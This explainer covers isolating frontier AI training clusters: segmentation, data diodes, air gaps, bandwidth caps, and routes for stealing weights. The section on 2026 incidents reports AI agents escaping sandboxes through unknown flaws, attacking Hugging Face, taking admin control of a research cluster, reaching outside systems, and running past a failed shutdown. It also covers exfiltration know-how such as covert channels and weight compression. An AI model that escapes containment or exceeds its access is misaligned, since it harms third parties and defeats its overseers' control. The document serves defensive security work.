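# Network segmentation and air-gapping of frontier AI training clusters

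## What has to be isolated in a frontier training cluster?

Network segmentation divides a computer network into parts and restricts what may pass between them. Air-gapping removes every network connection to the outside, so data can enter or leave only on a disk or other physical medium. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and industrial plants have used both for decades. Security researchers now propose them for the clusters that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Such a cluster can connect hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it holds files that a thief could use immediately. It is also difficult to isolate, because it needs a steady supply of data and code and contains several separate networks.

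### Weights and checkpoints

A large AI model consists of an architecture, which is the fixed arrangement of its calculations, and weights, which are the learned numbers those calculations use. During training, the cluster runs a batch of data through the model, measures how wrong the predictions are, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error (the gradient), and applies the changes. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, with the same calculations but no changes to the weights.

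In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND singled out the weights as the asset to defend because they are the product of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights pays none of that. To run the stolen model, the thief needs some chips and the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or enforce its usage rules on it.

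Many copies of the weights exist before training ends. Hardware in clusters of this size fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks. Training software therefore periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage so that the run can resume from it. Late in a run, the newest checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

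Its size follows from two numbers, the count of weights and the bits that each one takes up. For a model with one trillion weights at 16 bits each:

10¹² weights × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

Sixteen-bit formats are common in AI training, and Guo and Tomlinson note a growing use of 8-bit formats, which would halve the checkpoint to 1 terabyte. A checkpoint used to restart training usually also contains the optimizer's state, a running record of recent changes to each weight, which makes it several times larger. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer's state, so 2 terabytes is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker has to move. The estimate also fits RAND's description of frontier models in 2024. RAND reported that their weights already reached terabytes and expected the models to grow substantially.

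### The four zones

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239, divides an AI data center into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. It is voluntary for private companies, and the public could comment on it until 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects the draft to matter anyway because earlier NIST security publications have ended up in federal procurement rules. The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related effort, although an attacker may well prefer to start with one of these.

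The **computing** zone contains the accelerators, the chips that do the training. Short, very fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the chips within a server or rack. The fabric, a high-speed network built on InfiniBand or a form of Ethernet, connects the racks. Machines on the fabric use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the other's operating system. Training needs this speed because thousands of accelerators must constantly exchange and combine their gradients.

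The same speed leaves little room for security checks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the lack of inspection and enforcement points in accelerator fabrics as a gap in existing standards. For now, putting a strong boundary around the whole fabric is more practical than policing traffic between individual accelerators.

**Data storage.** This zone holds the cluster's training data and checkpoints. Cheap object storage holds the raw data, and faster parallel file systems and local disks feed the accelerators. A storage network, which may be part of the main fabric or separate from it, carries datasets to the chips and checkpoints back. Each time the training software saves a checkpoint, 2 terabytes of weights cross that network. The weights are easier to steal from the storage zone, where they are kept as complete files, than from the computing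 zone, where they are scattered across the memory of many chips.

Nearly all intended contact with the outside world passes through the **access zone**. Users and administrators enter through this zone, which checks their identity and gives them command lines, web portals and other tools. It also contains data transfer nodes, which move large datasets between the cluster and outside storage at high speed. If the data center also serves requests from customers or applications, an AI gateway receives them and routes them to the right servers.

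**Management.** Administrators configure the cluster from this zone, which runs the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, the identity system, and the logging and monitoring tools. The zone also connects to each server's baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on the motherboard that can switch the server on and off, change its startup settings and install firmware, whatever the main operating system is doing. These controllers have their own management network, called "out-of-band" because it is separate from the network that carries the training traffic. If the management network is not isolated too, an attacker could use it to get into every server, even when the fabric is isolated.

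### What has to cross the boundary

No training cluster is self-sufficient. In ordinary work, six kinds of traffic pass between it and the outside.

1. *Training data* comes in, often in enormous volumes, from public websites, commercial suppliers and the developer's other systems.
2. *Code and packages* come in as well: the developer's own programs, open-source libraries such as PyTorch, drivers for the accelerators and firmware updates.
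3. *Logins* by researchers and administrators run in both directions, with commands going in and screens of results coming out.
4. *Monitoring logs* go out if the security team or the hardware supplier watches the cluster from elsewhere.
5. *Model outputs* go out when researchers test a model, or when a model working as an agent uses outside systems.
6. *Checkpoints* go out to other sites, either to continue training there or to put the model into service.

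Only the last item on this list requires weights to leave the cluster in bulk, which helps the defender. Training data is bulky but travels inward, and the logins, logs and outputs that travel outward are normally small next to a 2-terabyte checkpoint. A developer can in principle give the bulk weight transfers a separate, closely guarded path.

A large outbound stream of data is no longer suspicious when training spans several sites. Microsoft connects data centers in different places with dedicated fibre so that they can work on one model in near real time, as Guo and Tomlinson describe, and gradients and weights routinely flow between buildings. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) instead confine the weights to Weight Enclaves, innermost isolated networks that hold only the systems needing direct access to them. Each enclave must stay within a single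 facility, which they concede may make geographically distributed training infeasible.

### How weights can leave

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, draws on interviews with and input from 21 security experts. It distinguishes three routes by which an attacker who already has access could get the weights out.

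An intruder could steal a checkpoint by three routes. The most obvious is the main networks, where the intruder might copy the checkpoint to a data transfer node and send it out like any other dataset, or split it into pieces and hide them among logs or model outputs. The second is the management networks, which a security team may watch less closely if it concentrates on the main connections. The third is covert channels, which carry data through something not meant to carry it, such as heat, sound, radio emissions or the timing of events. Covert channels matter most where the ordinary connections have been removed.

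IAPS considers weights unusually defensible because of their size, since nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and moving them unnoticed is hard. Size does help protect weights on a network, especially a slow one, but a 2-terabyte checkpoint fits on one ordinary solid-state drive that a person could carry out in a bag. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the removal of devices and storage among its 44 methods of attack. Drives also leave the building for legitimate reasons, because disks fail regularly in a large cluster, and a faulty drive can still contain readable data. Physical removal therefore belongs alongside the three IAPS routes, particularly in a design that routinely relies on couriers and disks.

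Isolating the training cluster also protects only the copies of the weights inside it. RAND distinguished five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. A less secure copy in any of them gives a thief an easier target than the training cluster. Once a model is in public service, an attacker can also put large numbers of questions to it and train an imitation on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The imitation may be useful, and isolating the training cluster does not prevent distillation because the attacker does not need to copy the original weights.

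Thiergart and colleagues treat AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the cluster as a form of insider threat. They judge that the defences against such models overlap substantially with those against states. Both could use the same three network routes, but a model would need a human accomplice to physically remove a drive.

### RAND's five security levels

The amount of isolation a cluster needs depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defined a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. The 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues uses the same definitions.

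| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access |
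| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state help such as intercepted communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system would thwart most operations in that class. SL5 operations are also rarer than SL4 ones. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, while SL5 covers only the handful they care about most.

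These levels describe a developer's whole security, including guards, staff vetting and hardware suppliers. Isolation helps a developer reach a level but isn't enough by itself, because even a perfect network boundary doesn't stop a bribed engineer who is allowed into the building. RAND's scheme includes complete network isolation of stored weights only at SL5.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top two levels ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop everybody to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they describe their standard as a first draft. SL5 is best read as the goal of defending against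 a defined opponent, because nobody has shown that a particular list of measures achieves it.

### Three designs

*Logical segmentation* uses software rules and configuration to divide a shared physical network into separate parts, so a training cluster can block traffic from other systems that use the same cables and switches. The boundary is only as trustworthy as the control plane, the software that creates, configures and connects machines and networks, because anyone who controls that software can change the boundary.

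A *data diode* is hardware that physically limits data to one direction, for example a fibre link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A diode into the cluster can carry training data without letting the weights out over that link, and one out of the cluster can carry logs without letting commands in.

A cluster with an *air gap* has no connection to outside networks, so data enters or leaves only on physical media. Each of the six kinds of traffic must be carried by courier, be moved inside the air gap along with the people who need it, or stop.

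A developer can combine these approaches. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes using both strict partitioning and diodes at sites that run finished models. Wherever some outbound path remains, a bandwidth cap, which is a fixed limit on how much data may leave per second, can strengthen any of the three. The cap makes a checkpoint slow to steal, because 2 terabytes take a long time to send at a low rate.

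### Stealing weights, stealing ideas, sabotage

All this assumes an attacker who wants the file. Isolation does much less against attackers who want the ideas behind it or want the model to fail.

Ideas are the methods that make a model better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to apply it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of these methods are simple enough to explain in a conversation. The central mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An isolated cluster can keep the code and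 documents inside it from being copied over a network, but researchers still remember the ideas when they leave. A bandwidth cap offers little protection because a few pages of text can pass through almost any limit.

Sabotage requires getting something into the cluster rather than out of it: a command that halts the run, an altered checkpoint, or poisoned training data that gives the model a hidden flaw. Isolation helps against the first two because it leaves fewer ways to reach the machines. Sabotage is still difficult to detect, because defective chips already produce wrong results without warning and engineers may mistake deliberate damage for an ordinary fault.

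Poisoned data is harder to keep out, since the cluster cannot train without outside data. A poisoned dataset can enter through an inward-pointing diode or on a courier's approved disk, just as a clean one can. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require a staging area, a separate system that holds incoming data until automated screening clears it. Human reviewers check whatever the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries, and that making it good enough will take research breakthroughs that may not come.

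## How does logical segmentation work, and how does it fail?

Logical segmentation requires no new wiring, so developers usually adopt it before other kinds of isolation. A training cluster needs several sets of rules because each set covers only part of the traffic.

### From the virtual network to the network card

The outermost layer is a virtual private network, which cloud companies often sell as a "virtual private cloud". (This is different from the encrypted tunnel of the same name that employees use to log in from home.) Customers of a cloud share its physical network. To keep their traffic separate, the provider's software wraps each packet, the small unit in which data travels, in an outer packet marked with the number of the customer's virtual network. Software at the other end removes the outer packet and delivers the original only to a machine in the network with that number.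 The customer can then split the virtual network into subnets, which are ranges of addresses with their own routing tables. If the training subnet's table has no route to the internet, the network drops any packet addressed there.

Where a route exists, firewall rules filter the traffic that may use it. A typical rule specifies the source address, the destination address, the protocol, and the port numbers that identify the service at each end. The firewall compares each new connection with its rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Under a deny-by-default policy, the last rule blocks every connection that no earlier rule matched, including those nobody anticipated. Cloud networks, by contrast, have commonly permitted all outbound traffic until the customer added a rule.

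Addresses are a poor way to identify internet services, because large services change theirs often and many unrelated sites can share one. An allow-listed proxy, a server that makes outside connections on behalf of other machines, filters by name instead. Training nodes may connect only to the proxy, which opens connections only to the sites on its list and records every request. The list restricts where data goes but not what is sent, so weights could leave if the list includes a storage service where anybody can open an account.

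Inside the cluster, many developers use Kubernetes, an open-source system that assigns programs to machines. It runs programs in small groups called pods, and unless an administrator changes the settings, every pod can connect to every other. A Kubernetes network policy selects pods by label, such as "training", and lists the connections they may make. Connections not on the list then fail. Kubernetes only stores the policy, and a separate network plugin has to enforce it on each machine. Some plugins lack that feature, so an administrator can see a correct policy in Kubernetes even though it has no effect.

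None of this applies to an InfiniBand fabric, which has its own form of segmentation. Each packet carries a 16-bit partition key. One bit marks the sender as a full or limited member of the partition, and the other 15 hold the partition's number, which gives 32,768 possible values. A network adapter drops any packet whose partition number is missing from its table. Limited members can communicate only with full members, so an operator can let many jobs share a storage server without letting the jobs reach one another. A program called the subnet manager fills in the tables. The keys aren't secret, so the protection depends on preventing unauthorized access to the subnet manager.

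The last mechanism enforces rules on the server's network card, because an intruder with full control of the server can delete rules that the server enforces on itself. Some network cards, often called data processing units, have their own processor, memory and operating system. The card checks each packet the server sends before it reaches the network. If the operator has blocked the server from configuring the card, the card's rules still apply to an intruder who controls the server's operating system.

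### One permitted connection and one blocked one

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a boundary built largely from these parts. In June 2024 the company's research clusters ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used Kubernetes to assign work. The clusters denied outbound traffic by default and allowed internet connections only to destinations on an allowlist. OpenAI kept that list short by using private links, which give a cloud service such as storage an address inside the customer's network, so traffic to it doesn't need an internet route.

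Suppose a training job on such a cluster needs a newer version of PyTorch. Its request to the proxy gets through because the Kubernetes policy for pods labelled "training" permits connections to the proxy's address on one port, and the subnet's firewall has a matching rule. The proxy finds the package site on its allowlist, opens its own connection, downloads the file and logs the transaction. The returning file needs no firewall rule of its own because the firewall tracks connections it has already permitted.

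An intruder who has taken over the same job might try to send a checkpoint to a rented server abroad. The Kubernetes policy blocks a direct connection because it doesn't list that address. If the intruder has full control of the machine and removes the policy, the network card or the subnet firewall blocks the connection instead. The proxy blocks requests to the server because its name isn't on the allowlist. Each attempt can also leave a log entry, which would look suspicious because a training job ordinarily has no reason to contact an unknown server.

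The example leaves out name lookups. Before connecting to a site by name, a computer normally has to look up the site's address through the domain name system (DNS). That lookup is also a message, so the rules have to cover it.

OpenAI also said that research sometimes requires exceptions, with other controls to compensate. An allowlist therefore needs regular upkeep, because researchers request new destinations, sometimes urgently, and an entry that was reasonable for one project can stay on the list after the project ends.

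### Why the fabric is hard to filter

Most of these controls apply to traffic entering or leaving the cluster, but in training far more data moves between the machines inside. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that this makes traditional segmentation and inline inspection less useful. In its gap analysis, it compared the assumptions of widely used security standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, with a data center that has one owner, one tenant and one purpose, training frontier models. Sharing a cluster between tenants is more complicated because it adds boundaries inside the fabric.

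Remote direct memory access (RDMA) causes much of the difficulty. On an ordinary connection, the operating system handles every packet, so a firewall on the host can check it. With RDMA, the operating system only helps with the setup, in which a program registers part of its memory with the network adapter and gives the other machine a key to it. After that, the adapters move data directly between the two machines' memories, bypassing the host firewall. A Kubernetes policy that blocks a pod's ordinary connections can therefore have no effect on its RDMA transfers.

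An operator could put the inspection in the fabric itself, but the volume is enormous. At 400 gigabits per second per accelerator, a common link speed, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators can send:

10,000 × 400 gigabits per second = 4 petabits per second

Inspection equipment would have to keep up with that traffic and add almost no delay. Accelerators exchange gradients in very short bursts, which Guo and Tomlinson say cause congestion at scale. In the usual form of training, the accelerators can't begin the next step until the exchange is complete, so one slow link can hold up thousands of chips. Reading the contents would be of limited use anyway, because gradients and weights are both long arrays of numbers, and a filter couldn't easily distinguish stolen weights from normal training traffic.

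Simple checks on a packet's label remain practical because adapters and switches can do them at full speed. They can separate one job from another but can't detect misuse inside a partition. An intruder there could copy a 2-terabyte checkpoint between machines very quickly, if storage kept up with a 400-gigabit link:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ bits per second) = 40 seconds

The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods that work in an office network may be impractical at this throughput, and that lost computing time makes containment decisions harder. A security team with an ambiguous alert has to decide whether to halt a run that occupies the entire cluster.

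### Controllers and firmware

All of these rules run on hardware that depends on firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. Guo and Tomlinson count threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centers face, and they include the firmware of management controllers, accelerators, storage controllers and network cards. Firmware runs below the operating system with high privileges and can bypass many ordinary security controls. Malicious code in a server's startup firmware can survive a wiped operating system, a new hard drive and a factory reset.

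An attacker can compromise a server through its baseboard management controller. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that give full remote access, memory flaws, and ways to move from the controller into the server. An attacker can use altered firmware to take over the operating system and any firewall or Kubernetes policy it enforces, while the configuration files may still look correct.

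The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier" because one compromise can spread through the whole cluster. It recommends treating the management network as Tier 0, the most sensitive class of network, and restricting every route to the controllers. Cards that enforce network rules help if an intruder has taken over the operating system, but they also add firmware the operator must trust. Only a few companies make this hardware, so buyers have little leverage over its security.

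Virtual machines and containers, the packages in which pods run their programs, depend on lower layers too. A program that breaks out of one can reach the underlying machine or its neighbours' memory, and Guo and Tomlinson note that attackers could also exploit the virtual network software. Their draft suggests a hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that verifies software before it runs. This defends well against altered startup firmware, but it doesn't help when an administrator has configured genuine software badly.

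### A boundary made of configuration

Each barrier has a setting that opens it, and somebody has to be able to change that setting.

| Barrier | What it checks | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual network and subnets | Network number and route | Cloud account administrators and the provider |
| Firewall rules | Addresses, protocol and ports | Network administrators |
| Allow-listed proxy | Name of the destination | Anyone who can edit the list or take over the proxy |
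| Kubernetes network policy | Pod labels, addresses and ports | Kubernetes administrators, or an intruder with full control of the machine |
| InfiniBand partition keys | Partition number | Anyone who controls the subnet manager |
| Rule-enforcing network card | Addresses, protocol and ports, outside the host | Anyone who controls the card's management system or firmware |

Several barriers are much stronger than one only if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three barriers has a 1% chance of being open at a given moment. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are open is 0.01³, or one in a million. If one administrator account can change all three and an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing it, the chance is at least one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times higher.

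The whole boundary can fail in three ways. An attacker can take over an account. Someone can make a mistake, such as leaving a test rule in place or putting a machine in the wrong subnet. Finally, the firewall must let through traffic for services that machines on both sides have to use, such as a package cache, name server or login system, so any flaw in those services also weakens the boundary.

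OpenAI's 2024 design had defences against errors and stolen accounts. The company kept its infrastructure settings as code, required several people to approve changes, and ran automated checks on every change, usually several times a day. Access to stored weights needed more than one approver and expired after a set period. Guo and Tomlinson recommend going further with a zero-trust design that authenticates and authorises every request, because firewalls and virtual private networks are often inadequate against insiders, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks. Zero trust limits what most stolen accounts can do, but it helps less if the account has permission to change the rules.

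### The boundary failures of 2026

In 2026, AI models got through logical boundaries while their developers were training or testing them. Most cases came from cybersecurity tests in which the models were looking for a hidden answer, and none of those described below began as an attempt to steal weights. They still show how such boundaries hold up against a persistent and skilled intruder. The three best-documented failures had different causes.

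OpenAI's most serious failure involved a shared service. The company ran its tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where a model can execute code. OpenAI (2026) said that the sandboxes had no direct internet access and could install software only through a package service inside its network. That service had an outside connection, and the models, working as many separate agents, reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), this first happened on 26 May, during training. An internal team saw signs of it that month, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand the wider implications. OpenAI rebuilt the service, but agents were online again by 8 July.

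From 10 July the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July they also moved through OpenAI's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert about unusual credential activity exposed them on 19 July. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand but had not found the flaws in the package service.

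Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI had since acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some incidents, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges (permissions that accounts hold all the time), changes that match the weaknesses.

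Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that test environments built by a partner, Irregular, had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the Claude models being tested didn't have to break out. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, including a database with several hundred rows of production data. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it about an hour later.

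Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs to find these cases but missed one. A later review of about 481 million transcripts covered this fourth incident, from January 2026, and found no others as severe. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, though it also judged the models' behaviour reckless. Neither company noticed the open connection until late July, about six months after the January incident, though checking every internet path before the tests began could have revealed it. OpenAI separately disclosed that its models had also had access to the public internet through a misconfigured environment at the same supplier, Irregular.

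On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was training on a search task with a stored, offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that a gap in DNS filtering let the agent reach the public internet, where it queried a chatbot. This was far less access than in July, but it happened a month after OpenAI had announced stronger network isolation, and the company again paused work on its most capable models. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

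OpenAI then used its own models to attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, listed escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The results give little reason to think that the list is complete. By November the company had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

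Some security specialists drew a stronger conclusion in July. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, said in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) that testing such models now requires a true air gap. The incidents support this for test environments, which can often run with everything they need inside. A training cluster would have to give up more traffic, so the case for cutting it off completely depends on how much that loss would matter.

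### What segmentation still achieves

The same incidents show why developers shouldn't abandon segmentation. Claude models needed no exploit to get online because the connection was already open, but OpenAI's agents had to find previously unknown flaws in the one service available to them. OpenAI said the search used a substantial amount of computing power. A boundary with few openings takes more skill and time to break through, and the defender has fewer services to patch and test.

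Internal boundaries also slow an intruder who has got past the first one. OpenAI's agents had internet access on 8 July but did not gain administrator access to the research cluster until 19 July. They were not trying to gain that access the whole time, so the gap is only a rough measure of the delay. Anthropic ran its tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. The error exposed other organisations, but this separation kept the models away from Anthropic's own systems.

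Segmentation also produces better logs, because it forces traffic through a few points where a refused connection or an unfamiliar destination stands out. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Human thieves leave no such reasoning, so network and system logs matter more for detecting them. If all outbound traffic has to pass through one proxy, a 2-terabyte transfer appears in the proxy's logs, and a security team can stop it if someone is watching at the time.

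## How much does a cap on outbound data add?

A bandwidth cap gives the security team more time to notice and stop a large transfer, and it slows an intruder with stolen passwords as much as anyone else. A lower cap adds more time, but it still has to leave room for the cluster's legitimate output, most of which is text.

### How long a theft takes

The minimum time for a theft depends on two numbers:

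time = size ÷ rate

A 2-terabyte checkpoint contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so at 1 megabit per second:

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 185 days

| Cap | Time to send 2 terabytes | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 31 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 3,100 tokens per second |

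The last column assumes 4 bytes per token, which is about right for English. One megabit per second is 125,000 bytes, or roughly 30,000 tokens, per second, which is enough text for more than 5,000 people to read continuously. Researchers can therefore still work with a model through text under a cap that stretches the theft to half a year, but they can't transfer much video or many large log files.

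A cap on outbound data slows the theft of a model's weights, which helps only if the defender notices the theft before it finishes or the model goes out of date in the meantime. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the first case. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft on any day, and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. At the paper's assumed daily chance of 0.1%, a thief who needs 185 days succeeds 83% of the time, and one who needs five years succeeds 16% of the time. Raising the daily chance to 1% also cuts the success rate of the 185-day theft to 16%, so making detection ten times as likely each day helps about as much as lowering the cap tenfold.

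The argument also depends on legitimate output being small. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, first posted in 2024, argued that a company's best model would probably generate no more than 10 to 100 times as many tokens over its whole life as it was trained on, because a company expecting heavier use would do better to spend more on training. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens of data per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would be trained on 20 trillion tokens. Even if it generated only that many, its output would be 80 terabytes of plain text, 40 times the size of the checkpoint, so the proposal relies on compressing the text before it leaves.

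The post, which claims no expertise in security, estimates a chance of about 25% that such limits could cheaply stop any theft short of physical entry, and about 60% that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. These are guesses about data centers that serve customers. A training cluster is an easier case, since it has no customers to answer and most of the text that models generate during training can stay inside.

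### Limits in software and limits in hardware

Anthropic introduced a first version of the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the systems that hold Anthropic's model weights. They were among more than 100 new security controls. Many of the others followed established practice, but Anthropic considered this one experimental. If monitoring detects unusual bandwidth use, security systems can block the traffic.

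Anthropic gave no figure for the limit. It expected limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. The early benefit came from the work of setting a limit, because engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why, and this improved their ability to detect attacks. The protections were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic described the controls as preparation for air-gapped networks in case those become necessary. Its staff have since co-written research on shrinking model outputs and on detecting weights hidden in them, both of which would make a cap more effective.

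A detect-and-block control relies on software to count the traffic, detect a problem and respond. An intruder with full administrator access, like the access OpenAI's agents gained to a research cluster in July 2026, might be able to raise the limit or turn off the alarm.

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 Standard builds on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. Its version of control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires hardware to restrict the rate of all data leaving a Weight Enclave. Monitoring is still mandatory, but the cap is meant to hold even if every alarm fails. Each developer chooses its own limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Redwood Research suggested using outbound cables that physically cannot carry more than a low rate, splitting the optical signal, and feeding the copies to several independent counters made from different hardware.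 Counting bits is simple, so a developer could build these counters from scratch and keep them off the internet.

SC-7(10) rests on the stated assumption that the protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where this is false, Thiergart and colleagues require other controls instead. To keep it true, they suggest moving systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, removing a model's written reasoning before sending out its answer, or sending summaries of results in place of the raw data. Each saves bandwidth by moving work inside the boundary, where access is harder and software restrictions are stricter. A low cap therefore mostly inconveniences researchers.

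### Compression helps both sides

The 185-day figure assumes that the thief sends the checkpoint without compressing it. Developers already compress models to run them cheaply, but their methods must produce a model that runs fast. A thief can accept a copy that needs slow and expensive repair. Brown and colleagues designed a method for that situation. It divides the weights into small groups, replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared codebook, and then repeats this for the remaining error up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights and briefly trains the model to restore its abilities.

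Brown and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-1.5B, reducing its 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits each to an average of 1.15. After repair training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the compressed file must have preserved most of the model's knowledge. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. At 16-fold, a 2-terabyte checkpoint shrinks to 125 gigabytes, which takes just under 12 days to send over a 1-megabit-per-second link.

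The evidence for larger models is weaker. On Qwen2-7B, compression to about 1.5 bits per weight lowered the MMLU score from 70.5% to 48.5%, though the repair training was only a twentieth as long. Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold, based on how closely the restored numbers matched the originals, but they did not test whether the restored model worked. If it did, and if a frontier model behaved the same way, a 2-terabyte model would shrink to 12.5 gigabytes and take about 28 hours to send out at 1 megabit per second.

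A developer should therefore size the cap for a compressed copy. At 10 kilobits per second, sending 125 gigabytes takes about three years, while the link can still carry about 300 tokens of plain text per second. Making the weights harder to compress does not help much. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to do this, the cost of compression rose by only 3–10%.

The defender can also compress the strong model's answers if both ends of the link hold the same weak language model, one whose theft the developer could tolerate. The sender uses the weak model to predict each token of the answer, and encodes more predictable tokens in fewer bits. A token to which the weak model assigns probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits, so a token given 90% takes 0.15 bits and one given 1% takes 6.6. The receiver runs the same weak model to recover the text. Redwood Research thought that this might shrink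 text 100-fold.

Measured results are more modest but still useful. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, report that earlier methods of this type shrink text such as Wikipedia articles to about a tenth of their size. They halved the size of compressed chatbot answers by adapting the weak model to the subject of the conversation. If exact wording doesn't matter, the strong model can first rewrite its answer more concisely, which reduces the compressed version to about 3% of the original size. At that ratio, a 10-kilobit link could deliver the content of about 10,000 tokens per second, which more than offsets the thief's 16-fold gain.

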